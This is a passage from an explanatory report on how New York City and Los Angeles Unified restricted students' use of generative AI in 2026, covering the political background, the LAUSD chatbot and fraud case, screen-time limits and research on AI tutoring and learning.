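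At that point, he was considering a much narrower restriction than the eventual ban. He said the department was looking closely at limits for the youngest students, "particularly those ages three to five". By September, the cutoff had moved up to eighth grade. Neither he nor Mamdani described how that had happened at the press conference that month.

The day after Samuels spoke, Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, who has long supported AI for teachers, called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools. In the second week of June, 29 of the City Council's 51 members wrote to Mamdani and Samuels asking for an immediate pause. They complained that the draft had no measures to address AI's risks to learning, basic skills, mental health and the environment (Fordham, 2026, *NYC council members urge pause on AI rollout in schools*). They also criticised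 its treatment of student data and the lack of engagement with parents and teachers, ArcaMax reported.

The Council does not set school policy, so the letter could not force a change. Mamdani responded that he was considering every option, and he blamed the previous administration for having "hit the gas on AI". Work on the guidance did begin under his predecessor, but his own chancellor had published and defended it.

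At a Council hearing on 24 June, education officials struggled to say how many schools used AI products, or which ones. Individual schools buy most software, and the department does not always track the purchases. Officials also told the Council that the final guidance would be late.

On 6 July, Samuels emailed principals and asked them to stop buying educational software until the guidance was ready. Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026) described this as the most concrete step the city had yet taken to limit AI. The pause applied broadly, though many schools use software for basic tasks such as recording grades and attendance, and often have to reorder long-used programs each year. Samuels exempted software needed for mandated services or for opening schools. One Manhattan principal said the school had already built its budget and planned its programmes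 around tools it might not be able to buy. Two weeks before classes, principals were still waiting for the policy and for permission to buy software, according to Chalkbeat's *New year, no software for NYC schools*.

The policy leaked on the night of 1 September, before Mamdani and Samuels officially announced it the next morning. *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026) gave details of a presentation by officials that week, based on descriptions from four people who spoke on condition of anonymity.

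A reporter asked Mamdani how the city had moved from its March plan to a ban. He credited Samuels and said the March release was "intended to be the beginning of a conversation", according to the NYC Mayor's Office transcript. Samuels had called it "the beginning, not the end" in March, but the next step he promised was a playbook on how to use AI, and nothing in the plan suggested a ban.

Council Member Rita Joseph gave a more direct explanation at the same event. She told parents that they had signed petitions and filled inboxes, and that "Government listened". Samuels, in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, also credits feedback from the spring. It's hard to separate the local campaign from the wider turn against AI in schools, which officials had cited in June when they delayed the guidance. Several speakers also had the state's school phone ban in mind. Haimson had written in the petition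 that the ban succeeded but came ten years too late, and State Senator Jabari Brisport said he was glad not to be waiting another decade to act on AI.

### What the campaign got

| The petition asked for | The city's September policy |
|---|---|
| Two years | One year |
| Every grade | 2-K through eighth grade, with limited use in high school |
| A pause on student-facing AI, including AI inside curricula | Granted through eighth grade, but only for generative AI |
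| A pause on products that mine student data | No separate pause; the existing privacy review continues |
| No new contracts for products that use AI | Purchases resumed, with extra checks on smaller ones |
| A way to assess risks to learning, privacy and the environment | A promised review of every tool, with no environmental test among its published criteria |

The coalition therefore won most of what it wanted for younger children and much less for teenagers. The city also added limits on individual screen time, which the petition had not requested. Asked why he chose one year when parents wanted two, Mamdani said the city needed a set period after which it could judge the results. Fairplay, which had led the coalition in April, still wanted the second year, according to Fortune's *Mamdani to New York City kids* (2026).

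### Carroll's state bill

State Assemblymember Robert Carroll had proposed the same grade cutoff for all of New York State well before the city adopted it. His bill, A9190, dates from 3 November 2025 and would keep AI out of classrooms before ninth grade. At the September announcement, he called the bill "very similar" to the city's policy.

Carroll's bill is in some ways stricter than the city's policy. New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the education law* (2025) defines AI to include any machine-based system that makes decisions using algorithms, machine learning or data-driven modelling. The bill would therefore probably ban the maths programs that pick ready-made problems for each child, which the city still allows. It also has no end date and, unlike the city's policy, makes no exception for students who are learning English. Teachers could still use AI for planning and administration.

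The main exception allows AI "for diagnostic purposes or explicit instruction interventions for students with disabilities". The wording leaves it unclear whether a school could use an AI reading test on all its students or only on those with disabilities. When Carroll summarised the bill in a January newsletter (New York State Assembly, 2026), he left out the reference to disabilities, which suggests that he intended the broader reading.

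The bill has made little progress. It went to the Assembly's Education Committee on 7 January 2026, according to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50, and another tracker, LegiPlex, showed no further action as of late June. On 30 April, Senator Robert Jackson introduced an identical bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the education law* (2026). The current two-year legislative session ends this month, so both sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in January.

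In August, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a competing bill that would go further on screens, with largely pencil-and-paper teaching through fifth grade and shared computers in middle school. High school students could have their own school computer only if their parents agreed. Gould (2026) reported in *Make classrooms analog again?* that the bill would also ban chatbots and generative AI.

The state Education Department prefers to leave the matter to districts. At an Assembly hearing on 1 December, its officials argued that districts were best placed to choose their own tools and were already doing the work. According to Clark (2026), in *'Shame on you'*, Carroll asked whether the state should really have more than 730 separate AI policies, one for each district. Michael Benedetto, who chairs the Education Committee, did not say which approach he preferred for AI, but he told the hearing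 that he had opposed the statewide phone ban because he trusted districts to act on their own.

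## What did Los Angeles Unified decide, and who decided it?

For the 2026-27 school year, Los Angeles Unified has blocked students in every grade from using generative AI on district laptops and tablets. Senior administrators imposed the block without a vote of the elected school board or a public announcement. It became public on 2 September, when they mentioned it at the first meeting of a committee that the board had created to recommend an AI policy.

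### What the block covers

The district enforces the block mainly through its web filter. On district Chromebooks, the filter blocks any website or app that it classes as an AI tool, and a similar program does the same on tablets, according to Dale in *LAUSD students barred from AI use, in a surprise to school board*.

Officials say the restriction covers generative AI. LAUSD's *Responsible Use Policy*, the district's rules for its computers and networks, includes computer code among the things generative AI can produce. If administrators are using that definition, a twelfth-grader learning to program loses access to AI coding assistants as well as ChatGPT.

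Google Search is harder to block because it now puts AI-written summaries on its results pages. The district told students not to interact with the summaries, according to Klein (2026) in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. Students can still see them when they search.

*LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that teachers may still use AI on district devices. The district's classroom technology agreement with United Teachers Los Angeles, the teachers' union, describes generative AI as a tool for educators (UTLA, 2025). The agreement, which runs until June 2028, acknowledges teachers' use of AI without guaranteeing it, but a ban on that use would have been in tension with the agreement.

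The district had no policy in September on what students could do with their own devices, Chief Academic Officer Pia Sadaqatmal told the committee. What happens on a personal laptop depends on the account a student uses:

- If a tenth-grader signs in with a personal account at home, the district has no means of stopping her from asking Claude to draft her history essay.
- If she signs in to her district profile on the same laptop, the filter blocks AI tools there too, according to Dale.

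Blume describes the second case slightly differently. He reports that Douglas Le, the interim chief information officer, said the district could track students' use of AI through their school accounts, which implies that some of it might get past the filter. Both descriptions could be right if the filter blocks the tools it recognises and records students' other activity.

Los Angeles officials announced no exceptions for students, while New York's policy exempts assistive technology and students learning English. IEPs and 504 plans are also legally binding in Los Angeles, so the district must still provide any tool a student's plan requires, even one that uses generative AI. But no published exemption covers students who find an AI reading aid helpful and don't have it in a plan.

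### The rule it replaced

Under the previous rule, students aged 13 and over could use district-approved generative AI tools. A district spokesperson told K-12 Dive, an education news site, that students first had to complete lessons in digital citizenship (how to behave safely and responsibly online) and review the responsible use policy. Dale's *How will LAUSD students use AI?* reports that students could use the tools only at their teacher's direction.

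The block covers every grade, but only teenagers lost permission to use AI, because younger students did not have it. Grades 8 to 12 are five of the district's 14 grades, so they would have about 135,000 of its 378,000 students if all grades were the same size. Some seventh-graders also turn 13 during the year. Presumably fewer students had completed the lessons and were using AI in class. For younger children, the change may be that the filter now enforces an existing rule.

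New York made roughly the opposite choice about age. It lets sixteen-year-olds use an AI image generator in a supervised design course if the work calls for it. In Los Angeles, students that age could use an approved generator last year but can't open it on a school laptop now.

It is unclear whether the district has repealed the old rule or only suspended it. The spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restrictions were in place while the district reviewed safeguards and the use of AI in teaching, which sounds more like a suspension. If so, the old rule could return when the review ends, unless the board adopts a new one first.

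### The meeting of 2 September

The Generative AI Ad Hoc Committee met for the first time that Wednesday morning. Sadaqatmal and Le, who were there to explain how the district handled AI, told board members that students could not use generative AI on district devices until further notice. Parents who had come to ask for a moratorium learned that one was already in effect.

Kelly Gonez, who chairs the committee, had believed older students could still use AI after finishing the required lessons. She said that even as a board member, she was "under the expectation that we were still operating under last year's policy". The day before the meeting, Dale had also reported the old rule as current.

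Gonez largely agreed with the block once she knew about it. She told Dale she didn't expect the pause to last forever, but that it gave the district a chance to think through its future policy.

Nick Melvoin, another board member on the committee, also did not oppose the block, but he raised two problems with how it had come about. The first was that, judging by the faces in the room, many parents did not know about it, including some who worked for the district. He said that if students were not allowed to use generative AI, the district should say so publicly.

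He was also uneasy that administrators had taken such a significant step without the board. Blume quotes him as saying, "That didn't really come from the board, so I'm of two minds."

The district partly answered the complaint about publicity that day. Its spokesperson confirmed the restriction to K-12 Dive by email in the evening, and Sadaqatmal gave LAist an interview. She called AI an emerging technology and said the district would adapt as needed and aim to "keep teaching and learning at the center of our decision". Her comments explain why administrators were cautious but not why they hadn't told the board. Neither Blume nor Dale reports that administrators answered the question of authority.

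### Whether the June vote covered AI

Blume reported that administrators imposed the moratorium on their own authority, in the spirit of complying with the board's unanimous vote in June to limit students' screen time. Neither he nor Dale names who gave the order or says whether Andrés Chait, the superintendent since June, approved it.

The June resolution is weak support for an AI ban. It set no limits on students' use of AI, according to Dale. It created the committee to develop recommendations for the full board to vote on. The board had chosen this process for deciding how to deal with AI, and administrators acted before it began.

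There is a reasonable case for what the administrators did. Running the web filter is ordinary administrative work, and a temporary block leaves the board free to choose any policy later. The district had done much the same when it blocked ChatGPT in December 2022. Melvoin said that the board had not made the decision, but he did not say that administrators lacked the power to make it.

Although the block is temporary, the committee must now decide whether to restore teenagers' access to AI, rather than whether to take it away from those who were allowed to use it. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition in both cities to any loosening of the restrictions. The board doesn't seem to have voted since September to approve or overturn the block.

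### When it began

The block was already working when officials described it on 2 September, but the district has not said when it started. Some reports imply that it began that day. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026), for example, describes Los Angeles imposing its moratorium hours after New York's announcement. Blume and Dale give much fuller accounts of the meeting, and both describe officials revealing a restriction that was already in place.

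Administrators cited the June vote as their reason, so they presumably acted in the two to three months after it. They most likely did so at the start of the school year, when the screen-time limits for younger children also took effect. Gonez seems to have thought so too, since she said the policy was different "this school year". Dale's report of 1 September doesn't contradict this, because the district could have changed the filter without telling anyone outside the administration.

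### No published policy

The district does not appear to have published a written policy or bulletin on the block. The public accounts of it are the officials' remarks to the committee, the spokesperson's email and the interview with Sadaqatmal. In its notice about the screen-time guidelines, LAUSD writes about balancing digital and non-digital learning but does not mention an AI block.

The district has put its rules on AI in writing before. It revised its responsible use policy some time after September 2023 specifically to cover AI tools. That policy goes back to a rule the board adopted in 2002 to comply with the federal Children's Internet Protection Act, so its link to the board is also clearer than the block's.

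Without a written policy, parents cannot look up whether a school may request an exception, who would grant it, or when the block ends. According to Blume, the committee heard that the block would last "until further notice", while the spokesperson told K-12 Dive that it would last for the 2026-27 school year. Both could be true if the district plans to review the block next summer, but it has not publicly committed to lifting it then. Administrators imposed the block without a vote and could presumably lift it early the same way.

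### The committee's work since September

The committee has three members: Gonez, Melvoin and Tanya Ortiz Franklin. Gonez told Dale that the committee should put students' health, wellbeing and development first while also preparing them for the world they will enter after school. At the September meeting, Ortiz Franklin said she looked forward to helpful applications of AI, such as one that would help parents understand the district's budget.

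The committee can only make recommendations to the board. It is due to report by the end of the school year, and Gonez expects a vote in 2027. Even if all three committee members agree, they will need the support of at least one of the other four board members.

LAUSD's *Generative AI Ad Hoc Committee* (2026) provides an agenda, presentations and video in English and Spanish for the committee's first meeting. No similar record or news report seems to be available for the second meeting, scheduled for 21 October, so it's not clear what members discussed or whether they met as planned.

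The next meeting is due on Wednesday 9 December, and its agenda did not appear to be public as of 5 December. Three more follow, on 20 January, 3 March and 7 April 2027. All are scheduled for 10am, which is inconvenient for many working parents and students, although people can watch online or comment by phone. If the committee keeps to these dates, it will finish in April, the same month New York's Technology in Schools Coalition is due to make its recommendation.

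LAist's *LAUSD wants to hear from parents about how the district should use AI* (2026) reported in mid-November that the district was seeking parents' views. The responses could show what families want, but not whether the block has helped students learn.

There is no sign that the district has loosened or lifted the block since September, but Google may force a decision before the committee finishes. The company announced that schools could not use its search engine unless they opted in to AI. The district was reviewing the announcement on 9 November, according to *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026). Opting in would be hard to reconcile with a ban on generative AI for every student, while refusing would mean giving up Google Search in class. Administrators might again have to make an important choice about AI before the board has voted on a policy.

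### The two districts compared

*The largest US school districts restrict student AI use* (Sequeira, 2026) and Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* both describe the Los Angeles restriction as broader than New York's. It does cover more grades, but New York's ban applies to more children, nearly 600,000, and its rules are written down.

| | New York City | Los Angeles Unified |
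|---|---|---|
| Grades covered | 2-K through eighth grade, with limited use in high school | Every grade, from transitional kindergarten through twelfth |
| Devices | Not defined by device; covers software that schools use with students | District laptops and tablets, and personal devices while a student is signed in to a district profile |
| Exceptions for students | Assistive technology in an IEP or 504 plan; tools for English learners; supervised career courses and five pilots in high school | None announced |
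| Legal form | Published policy, announced by the mayor and chancellor | Administrative decision without a board vote; apparently no published policy |
| End date | End of the 2026-27 school year, unless the city extends or amends it | 2026-27 school year, according to the spokesperson; "until further notice", as the committee heard |

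## How did Los Angeles Unified come to limit classroom technology?

Los Angeles Unified spent more than a decade trying to give its students more technology. It promised them all iPads in 2013, handed out laptops and tablets during the pandemic, and launched its own AI chatbot in 2024. The iPad programme and the chatbot collapsed, and FBI investigations followed both. The school board began restricting technology with a phone ban in June 2024. In 2026, after a year of pressure from parents, it also limited the time students could spend on the district's own devices.

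### The iPad programme

The district announced in 2013 that it would give every student an iPad within two years. It had about 650,000 students at the time, according to *Nation's 2nd Largest District Moves to Limit Student Screen Use* (Langreo and Prothero, 2026). Officials expected the plan to cost more than $1 billion, including better wireless networks in schools.

The first schools received the tablets before the publisher Pearson had finished the lessons that came with them. Within weeks, high school students had worked out how to get past the security settings and open sites such as YouTube and Facebook. *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) also lists a slow rollout, little use in classrooms and a lack of training for teachers as problems.

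The way the district had chosen its suppliers caused even more trouble. In August 2014, newly public emails showed that Superintendent John Deasy and his deputy had discussed the project with Apple and Pearson before the district invited bids. Deasy denied wrongdoing, suspended the contract that month and resigned in October. His successor, Ramon Cortines, abandoned the contract in December, after FBI agents collected records from the district. The FBI investigation ended without charges.

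The district kept its goal of a device for every student after the iPad contract ended. When schools closed during the pandemic, it set out to give all students devices so that those without a computer at home could attend lessons. Board member Nick Melvoin, who later led the effort to limit screens, called the devices "a necessary lifeline" in that period, but he thought schools relied on them too heavily once students returned to the classroom.

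### What "Ed" was meant to do

Superintendent Alberto Carvalho launched "Ed", an online platform with a chatbot, on 20 March 2024. The platform brought together a student's grades, assignments, academic recommendations and mental health referrals, and the chatbot was supposed to answer questions about them in several languages. Carvalho gave the example of a student who was falling behind in reading. Ed would notify her and offer a link to extra help, which she could open without signing in again.

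He called it a "game changer" that would "accelerate learning at a level never seen before", according to Education Week (2024). But the chatbot answered only questions it recognised and might respond to others with "Ask your teacher", a district official told the Los Angeles Times. The newspaper described the answers students got at the launch as rather boilerplate but potentially helpful.

Torrey Trust, a professor of learning technology at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, saw "really great potential" in putting information in one place for parents and students. But she told Education Week that people shouldn't simply accept that an AI tool would transform anyone's life.

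### The collapse of AllHere

The district hired AllHere, a small Boston company, to build Ed. The company had previously made a chatbot that answered parents' common questions about school, as part of its work on reducing absence. In June 2023 the board approved a contract worth up to $6.2 million after competitive bidding, according to LA School Report.

On 14 June 2024, AllHere told the district that it was shutting down almost entirely. It had put most of its staff on unpaid leave, and its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, was no longer chief executive. The district switched off the chatbot the same day, 86 days after its launch. The rest of the platform stayed online, but users had to find information through menus and links.

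The district had paid AllHere about $3 million for Ed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students* (2024). Ed is often described as a $6 million failure, but that figure was roughly the contract's maximum value. AllHere's bankruptcy records later valued the Los Angeles contract at $2.88 million, close to the amount still unpaid. The district stopped payment on a pending invoice, a spokesperson told LAist for *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD's AI chatbot, fails*.

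The spokesperson said nobody had made the district aware of "any red flags" about the company. But Chris Whiteley, a former AllHere engineering director, told The 74, an education news site, that he had warned district officials about how the chatbot handled student data and never received a reply. He said AllHere unnecessarily shared prompts containing students' personal details with other companies and sent seven of every eight requests through overseas servers. A district official said such conduct would breach the contract. Because Whiteley's warning was about privacy, the district could have received it and still been surprised by the company's financial collapse.

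The district had reason to examine a small company more closely before relying on it so heavily. Stephen Aguilar, who helps run a centre on generative AI at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that start-ups are under pressure to overpromise, and that responsibility ultimately "rests with the school district".

### The fraud case

In November 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged Smith-Griffin with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. They allege that she obtained nearly $10 million from investors by lying about AllHere's business. The table compares what she allegedly told potential investors in spring 2021 with what prosecutors say was true. Its source is the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024).

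| | What she allegedly told investors | What prosecutors say was true |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2020 | About $3.7 million | About $11,000 |
| Cash | About $2.5 million | About $494,000 |
| Major customers | Included the New York City and Atlanta school systems | No contract with either |

Prosecutors also accuse her of spending some of the money on her wedding and a down payment for a house. She is charged with defrauding AllHere's investors, not Los Angeles Unified.

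The case seems unresolved. Law360 reported in April 2025 that Smith-Griffin was in talks with prosecutors. Court records suggested she was still negotiating a plea deal in late February 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *Why a consultant with Carvalho ties got her Broward home raided* (2026). AllHere filed for bankruptcy in August 2024 and went into liquidation.

### Carvalho's departure

After the indictment, Carvalho said he would appoint a task force to find out what had gone wrong. The district had announced nothing more about the task force by March 2026, according to *2 years after $3 million deal with bankrupt chatbot firm* (Ding and Watson, 2026).

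By then Carvalho was under investigation himself. On 25 February 2026, FBI agents searched his home and the district's headquarters. They also searched the Florida home of Debra Kerr, a consultant who had represented AllHere and knew Carvalho from his 14 years running Miami's schools. Kerr had claimed in the bankruptcy case that AllHere owed her a $630,000 commission for closing the Los Angeles deal. The authorities gave no public explanation, but unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that the searches were related to the AllHere contract.

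Two days later, the board voted unanimously to put Carvalho on paid leave. He had already denied any personal part in choosing AllHere, and he now denied wrongdoing and asked for his job back. He resigned on 21 June, still on leave. Prosecutors had not charged him with a crime by then, and they had not charged Kerr when the Miami Herald wrote about her in February.

Andrés Chait, who had been acting superintendent since February, now runs the district. He started there as a kindergarten teacher and later became a principal and chief of school operations, according to ABC7's *LAUSD names Andrés Chait as new superintendent after Carvalho's resignation* (2026). The board passed both of its 2026 screen-time measures while he was acting superintendent.

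### Schools Beyond Screens

The parents' campaign began in 2025, well before the FBI searches. Lila Byock's son, a sixth-grader, had a school iPad to use throughout the day, and he watched YouTube and played Fortnite on it. Byock founded Schools Beyond Screens, a group of parents who wanted the district to reduce the screen time that schools required. Other parents complained that their children played games or scrolled through social media in class and that their grades were falling.

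The group organised through WhatsApp, ran petition drives and spoke at board meetings, according to an NBC News report quoted in Slashdot's *Why These Parents Want Schools to Stop Issuing iPads to Their Children*. Its members also pressed administrators for meetings and attended the district's listening sessions. By April 2026 it had 2,000 members in the Los Angeles area, according to the Washington Examiner's *Los Angeles schools take the lead in issuing classroom screen time limits* (2026). The group was small for a district of this size, but the board eventually adopted much of what it wanted.

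EdCal's *LAUSD considers limiting student screen use by grade spans* quotes the group's website as supporting technology that is "intentional, limited, transparent, and genuinely useful", and the group did not ask for schools without computers. Its members wanted different limits. Rachel Zernik hoped the district would ban screens up to perhaps fifth grade, while Bridie Lee wanted tighter limits for every grade from the start of the school year.

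Generative AI was among the biggest worries for Sandra Martinez Roe, the mother of a fourth-grader. She thought it was unregulated and poorly vetted, and she wanted the district to spend its money on nurses, therapists and teaching assistants instead.

Carvalho had called the parents' complaints "newly informed privilege", defended the devices as a matter of fairness to poorer students, and said that parents shared responsibility for how children used them. He had made a similar case for chatbots in 2023.

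### The April resolution

On 21 April 2026, the board voted 6-0, with one recusal, for a resolution ordering a screen-time policy. News reports called Los Angeles Unified the first major US school district to order one. Melvoin, the lead sponsor, told the board that the resolution was "not about going backwards".

The resolution gave administrators until June to write the policy and set out what it had to include:

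- maximum screen time for each grade;
- no student devices through first grade;
- no student-led use of YouTube or other streaming sites;
- no devices at lunch or recess for most elementary and middle school students.

It also encouraged schools to replace individual devices in grades 2 to 5 with computer labs or shared laptop carts, according to K-12 Dive.

The board also asked for a report on all the district's classroom technology contracts. In May, Melvoin was still calling for a thorough review of the contracts and how schools used them. Dale and Yu's (2026) coverage of the June vote does not mention any findings from the report.

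### From the May draft to the June policy

Administrators showed the board a draft on 19 May. They then collected feedback from nearly 19,000 people, who most often mentioned students' focus and attention. On 23 June the board approved a stricter version by another 6-0 vote. Board president Scott Schmerelson recused himself because he owns stock in Google, and the policy affects the company's Chromebooks and YouTube.

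| Grades | May draft | June policy | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preschool to 1 | None | None | August 2026 |
| 2-3 | 20 minutes a day | 20 minutes a day or 100 a week | November 2026 |
| 4-5 | 30 minutes a day | 30 minutes a day or 150 a week | November 2026 |
| 6-8 | 60-120 minutes a day, recommended | 60 minutes per subject a week, up to 360 in total | January 2027 |
| 9-12 | 90-180 minutes a day, recommended | 90 minutes per subject a week, up to 600 in total | January 2027 |

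The biggest change was for older students. The May draft recommended at most 600 minutes of screen time over five school days for a seventh-grader and 900 for a high school student. The June policy cut those totals to 360 and 600 and made them limits rather than recommendations. Melvoin proposed limits for each subject because secondary teachers would find it hard to coordinate a shared daily total across five or six classes.

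Homework counts towards the limits in every grade. If a seventh-grader types an English essay for 40 minutes in class on Monday, she has 20 minutes left for English that week, including homework. Six subjects at 60 minutes each would add up to the weekly maximum.

Los Angeles allows second-graders 20 minutes a day, while New York allows them none. Los Angeles is stricter for high school students, who have no limit in New York. In middle school, New York's recommended maximum comes to 225 minutes a week in class, compared with 360 in Los Angeles, although the Los Angeles figure includes homework.

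The Los Angeles policy exempts district and state tests and subjects that depend on computers, such as computer science, graphic design and yearbook. Students with disabilities may use a device for as long as they need.

Schools must block streaming services such as YouTube and any gaming platform the district has not approved. Administrators said in May that YouTube would be blocked by default but that teachers could open it for lessons. A fourth-grade teacher could show her class a clip of a volcano erupting, for example, but her students could not search for one themselves.

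### Why the limits start in stages

The district delayed the limits for older students partly because it had no way to measure how long they used devices, according to the Miami Herald's *Screens would be banned until 2nd grade under draft LAUSD plan* (2026). It expected to spend $1 million a year on software to track screen time and block content. Carts to store and charge laptops in elementary classrooms, where students would no longer keep their own, would cost up to another $4.25 million.

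As a result, the limits for middle and high schools have not yet begun. For the first half of the school year, a tenth-grader cannot use generative AI on a district laptop but can use the laptop for other work without a weekly limit. The board plans to update the policy every year.

### Minutes or quality

Richard Culatta objected to the April resolution because it limited screen time without considering how students used it. He heads ISTE+ASCD, an organisation for educators that promotes technology in teaching. "Not all screen time is equal," he told Langreo and Prothero, arguing that tools which support curiosity and creativity should not be treated like passive viewing. He also thought tracking rigid limits would burden teachers, and that districts should instead set clear principles for using technology in ways that suit a child's age and improve learning.

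Board vice president Rocío Rivas voted for the June policy but had similar doubts. She worried that schools would count minutes and audit classrooms instead of looking at what students learned, and that teachers would assign fewer multimedia projects. A sixth-grade science class making short films about the water cycle, for instance, could use its whole weekly allowance in one editing session.

Melvoin answered some of this criticism in June on PBS News Hour's *Why school districts are limiting screen time for students* (2026). He said teachers would not have to keep a log and the district would begin with persuasion rather than punishment. The aim was to stop technology from being the default. He also wanted teachers to think about homework and classwork together, so that if an assignment required online research at home, for example, they would use screens less during the day.

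His answer about the burden on teachers is fairly convincing if the tracking software works. He said less about quality. The policy treats some uses differently, blocking streaming and games and exempting computer science, but within an ordinary English lesson it counts 20 minutes of revising an essay the same as 20 minutes of clicking through a quiz. The advantage of a time limit is that parents and schools can easily tell whether a class has exceeded it, whereas they would find it much harder to agree on whether a lesson met Culatta's principles.

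The other main objection was about fairness. District officials warned that the policy could set back efforts to close the gap between students with good access to technology and those without. Mireya Garcia, a mother and grandmother whose family shares one computer, told the board she did not want the children to lose tools that helped them read and learn.

Melvoin, who began his teaching career in South Los Angeles, argued that poorer students had the most to gain from less screen time at school. He said these students already spend more time on screens at home because their parents often work several jobs. The district's research office also pointed out that some families can supervise device use more than others.

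Board staff told Garcia that students of any age could still borrow a device to take home, but accounts of how this works differ. Melvoin told PBS that families who need a device would opt in, while Dale and Yu describe parents opting out. Under an opt-in system, a family that doesn't know it has to ask could go without a device.

### The link to the AI block

The June policy, which Blume connects to the AI block, allows high school students up to ten hours a week on a device. It does not give AI a separate allowance, so a student could have used an approved chatbot in class for some of those hours without breaking the screen-time rules.

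Parents had asked for something much closer to the block. At the June meeting, Byock and other members of Schools Beyond Screens urged the board to adopt a moratorium on AI until its new committee issued guidance. The board did not adopt one that day, but administrators imposed something very similar within about ten weeks. They may have been responding to the campaign, but they have not publicly said so.

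The district did not turn against AI when its chatbot, Ed, failed. It was moving ahead with other AI projects in July 2024, as Chapman (2024) reported in *LA Unified faces criticism after collapse of splashy AI tool “Ed”*, and it still let teenagers use approved tools during the 2025-26 school year. Carvalho's departure is a more plausible influence on the block than Ed's failure, because the district lost its most prominent supporter of AI a few months before the block. However, Blume does not report any official mentioning either Carvalho or Ed at the September meeting.

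## What does research say about generative AI and children's learning?

Students usually do better work while using a chatbot, but it is much less certain that they know more afterwards. Students who used AI learned more than those who didn't in some experiments, about the same in several, and less in a few. Most of these experiments involved teenagers or university students. Few involved children under 14, who make up nearly all the students New York's ban covers, and hardly any involved children under 10.

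### Assisted performance and learning

A correct answer is weaker evidence that a student can solve a problem if she had a chatbot open, because she may have worked the answer out, followed an explanation or simply copied. To measure learning rather than assisted performance, which is how well students do with a tool, researchers have to test what students can still do later without the tool.

Studies of AI's effect on learning need a comparison group. In a randomised trial, chance decides which students get the AI, so the groups should be alike at the start and a difference at the end probably comes from the AI. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the strongest studies published up to September 2025. It found that some tools improved students' work while the students had access to them, but results were mixed once access ended.

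### The Turkish maths trial

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known trial of this kind, run at a large Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 took part in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. They practised maths in four 90-minute sessions and then took an exam without AI.

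One group practised without a chatbot. Another used a plain chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that would give them answers. A third used a version with guardrails, which drew on guidance from teachers and gave hints but not the answer. The table compares the two AI groups with the group that had no chatbot, using figures from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

| Chatbot | Practice problems solved | Later exam without AI |
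|---|---|---|
| Plain | 48% more | 17% lower |
| With guardrails | 127% more | About the same |

A simplified example shows how the same student can do better in practice but worse in the exam. Suppose Elif would solve four of ten practice problems on her own, struggle with the other six, and later score six out of ten in the exam.

- With the plain chatbot, she solves two problems herself and copies the answers to four more. Her practice score rises from four to six, a gain of 50%. But she has done less of the thinking, and in the exam she scores five instead of six, a loss of 17%.
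- With the guarded chatbot, hints help her solve nine practice problems. She does enough of the work herself to score six in the exam, the same as if she had practised alone.

The scores are invented, but the percentages are close to those in the trial. A teacher who saw only the practice sheets would think both chatbots had helped Elif.

The guardrails in this trial prevented the harm, but students who had them learned no more than those who practised alone. People still often cite the trial as evidence that guardrails make AI tutors work. Four sessions may have been too few to produce a benefit.

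### Trials of AI as a tutor

The clearest gains for teenagers come from programmes in which adults organised how students used AI. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested a World Bank after-school programme in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Students, typically aged 15, practised English with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. They worked in pairs for up to twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks in June and July 2024. Teachers opened each session with a prepared prompt and kept the pairs on task.

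The researchers chose participants by lottery from student volunteers. Those who won a place scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who did not, a gain that would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The researchers also report a larger overall effect of 0.31 standard deviations, but that test included questions about AI and digital skills, which the programme taught. The regular end-of-year English exam, on which participants scored 0.21 standard deviations higher, is better evidence because it covered the whole year's material.

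The students who lost the lottery in this trial apparently had no equivalent sessions, so the result combines the effect of AI with that of up to 18 extra hours of supervised English. It therefore does not show that a chatbot teaches better than a person. A human tutor, or even a quiet room and a good textbook, might have helped too. The World Bank team also calculates that the six weeks produced gains equal to 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. That figure is large partly because students in these schools usually gain little in a year.

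Kestin and colleagues (2025) had Harvard undergraduates switch between using an AI physics tutor at home and attending active-learning classes, in which students work on problems instead of just listening. Students learned more in less time with the tutor, and their median gain was more than double the gain in class, according to passages quoted in a re-analysis, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2026). This was a demanding comparison because active learning is a strong form of teaching. But Harvard undergraduates have already shown they can study on their own, and a twelve-year-old who is behind in fractions may not use a tutor as well.

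In a British trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15, Google's LearnLM, a model adapted for teaching, drafted replies to maths questions on the Eedi platform. Human tutors checked every reply and could edit it before sending. Over seven weeks, students did at least as well with these replies as with a human tutor's own, and were better at applying what they had learned to new topics. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the research team says the tutors approved the vast majority of drafts unedited, but that a different kind of study would be needed to measure longer-term learning.

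Researchers don't yet know which features make an AI tutor effective. The Turkish result suggests that withholding answers helps, but in a 2026 trial by Cao and colleagues with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the correct answer with an explanation scored higher on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. In England, Kreijkes and colleagues found that 344 students aged 14 and 15 understood and remembered a text better if they took notes, with or without a chatbot, than if they used the chatbot alone. But the students preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more.

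### Essays

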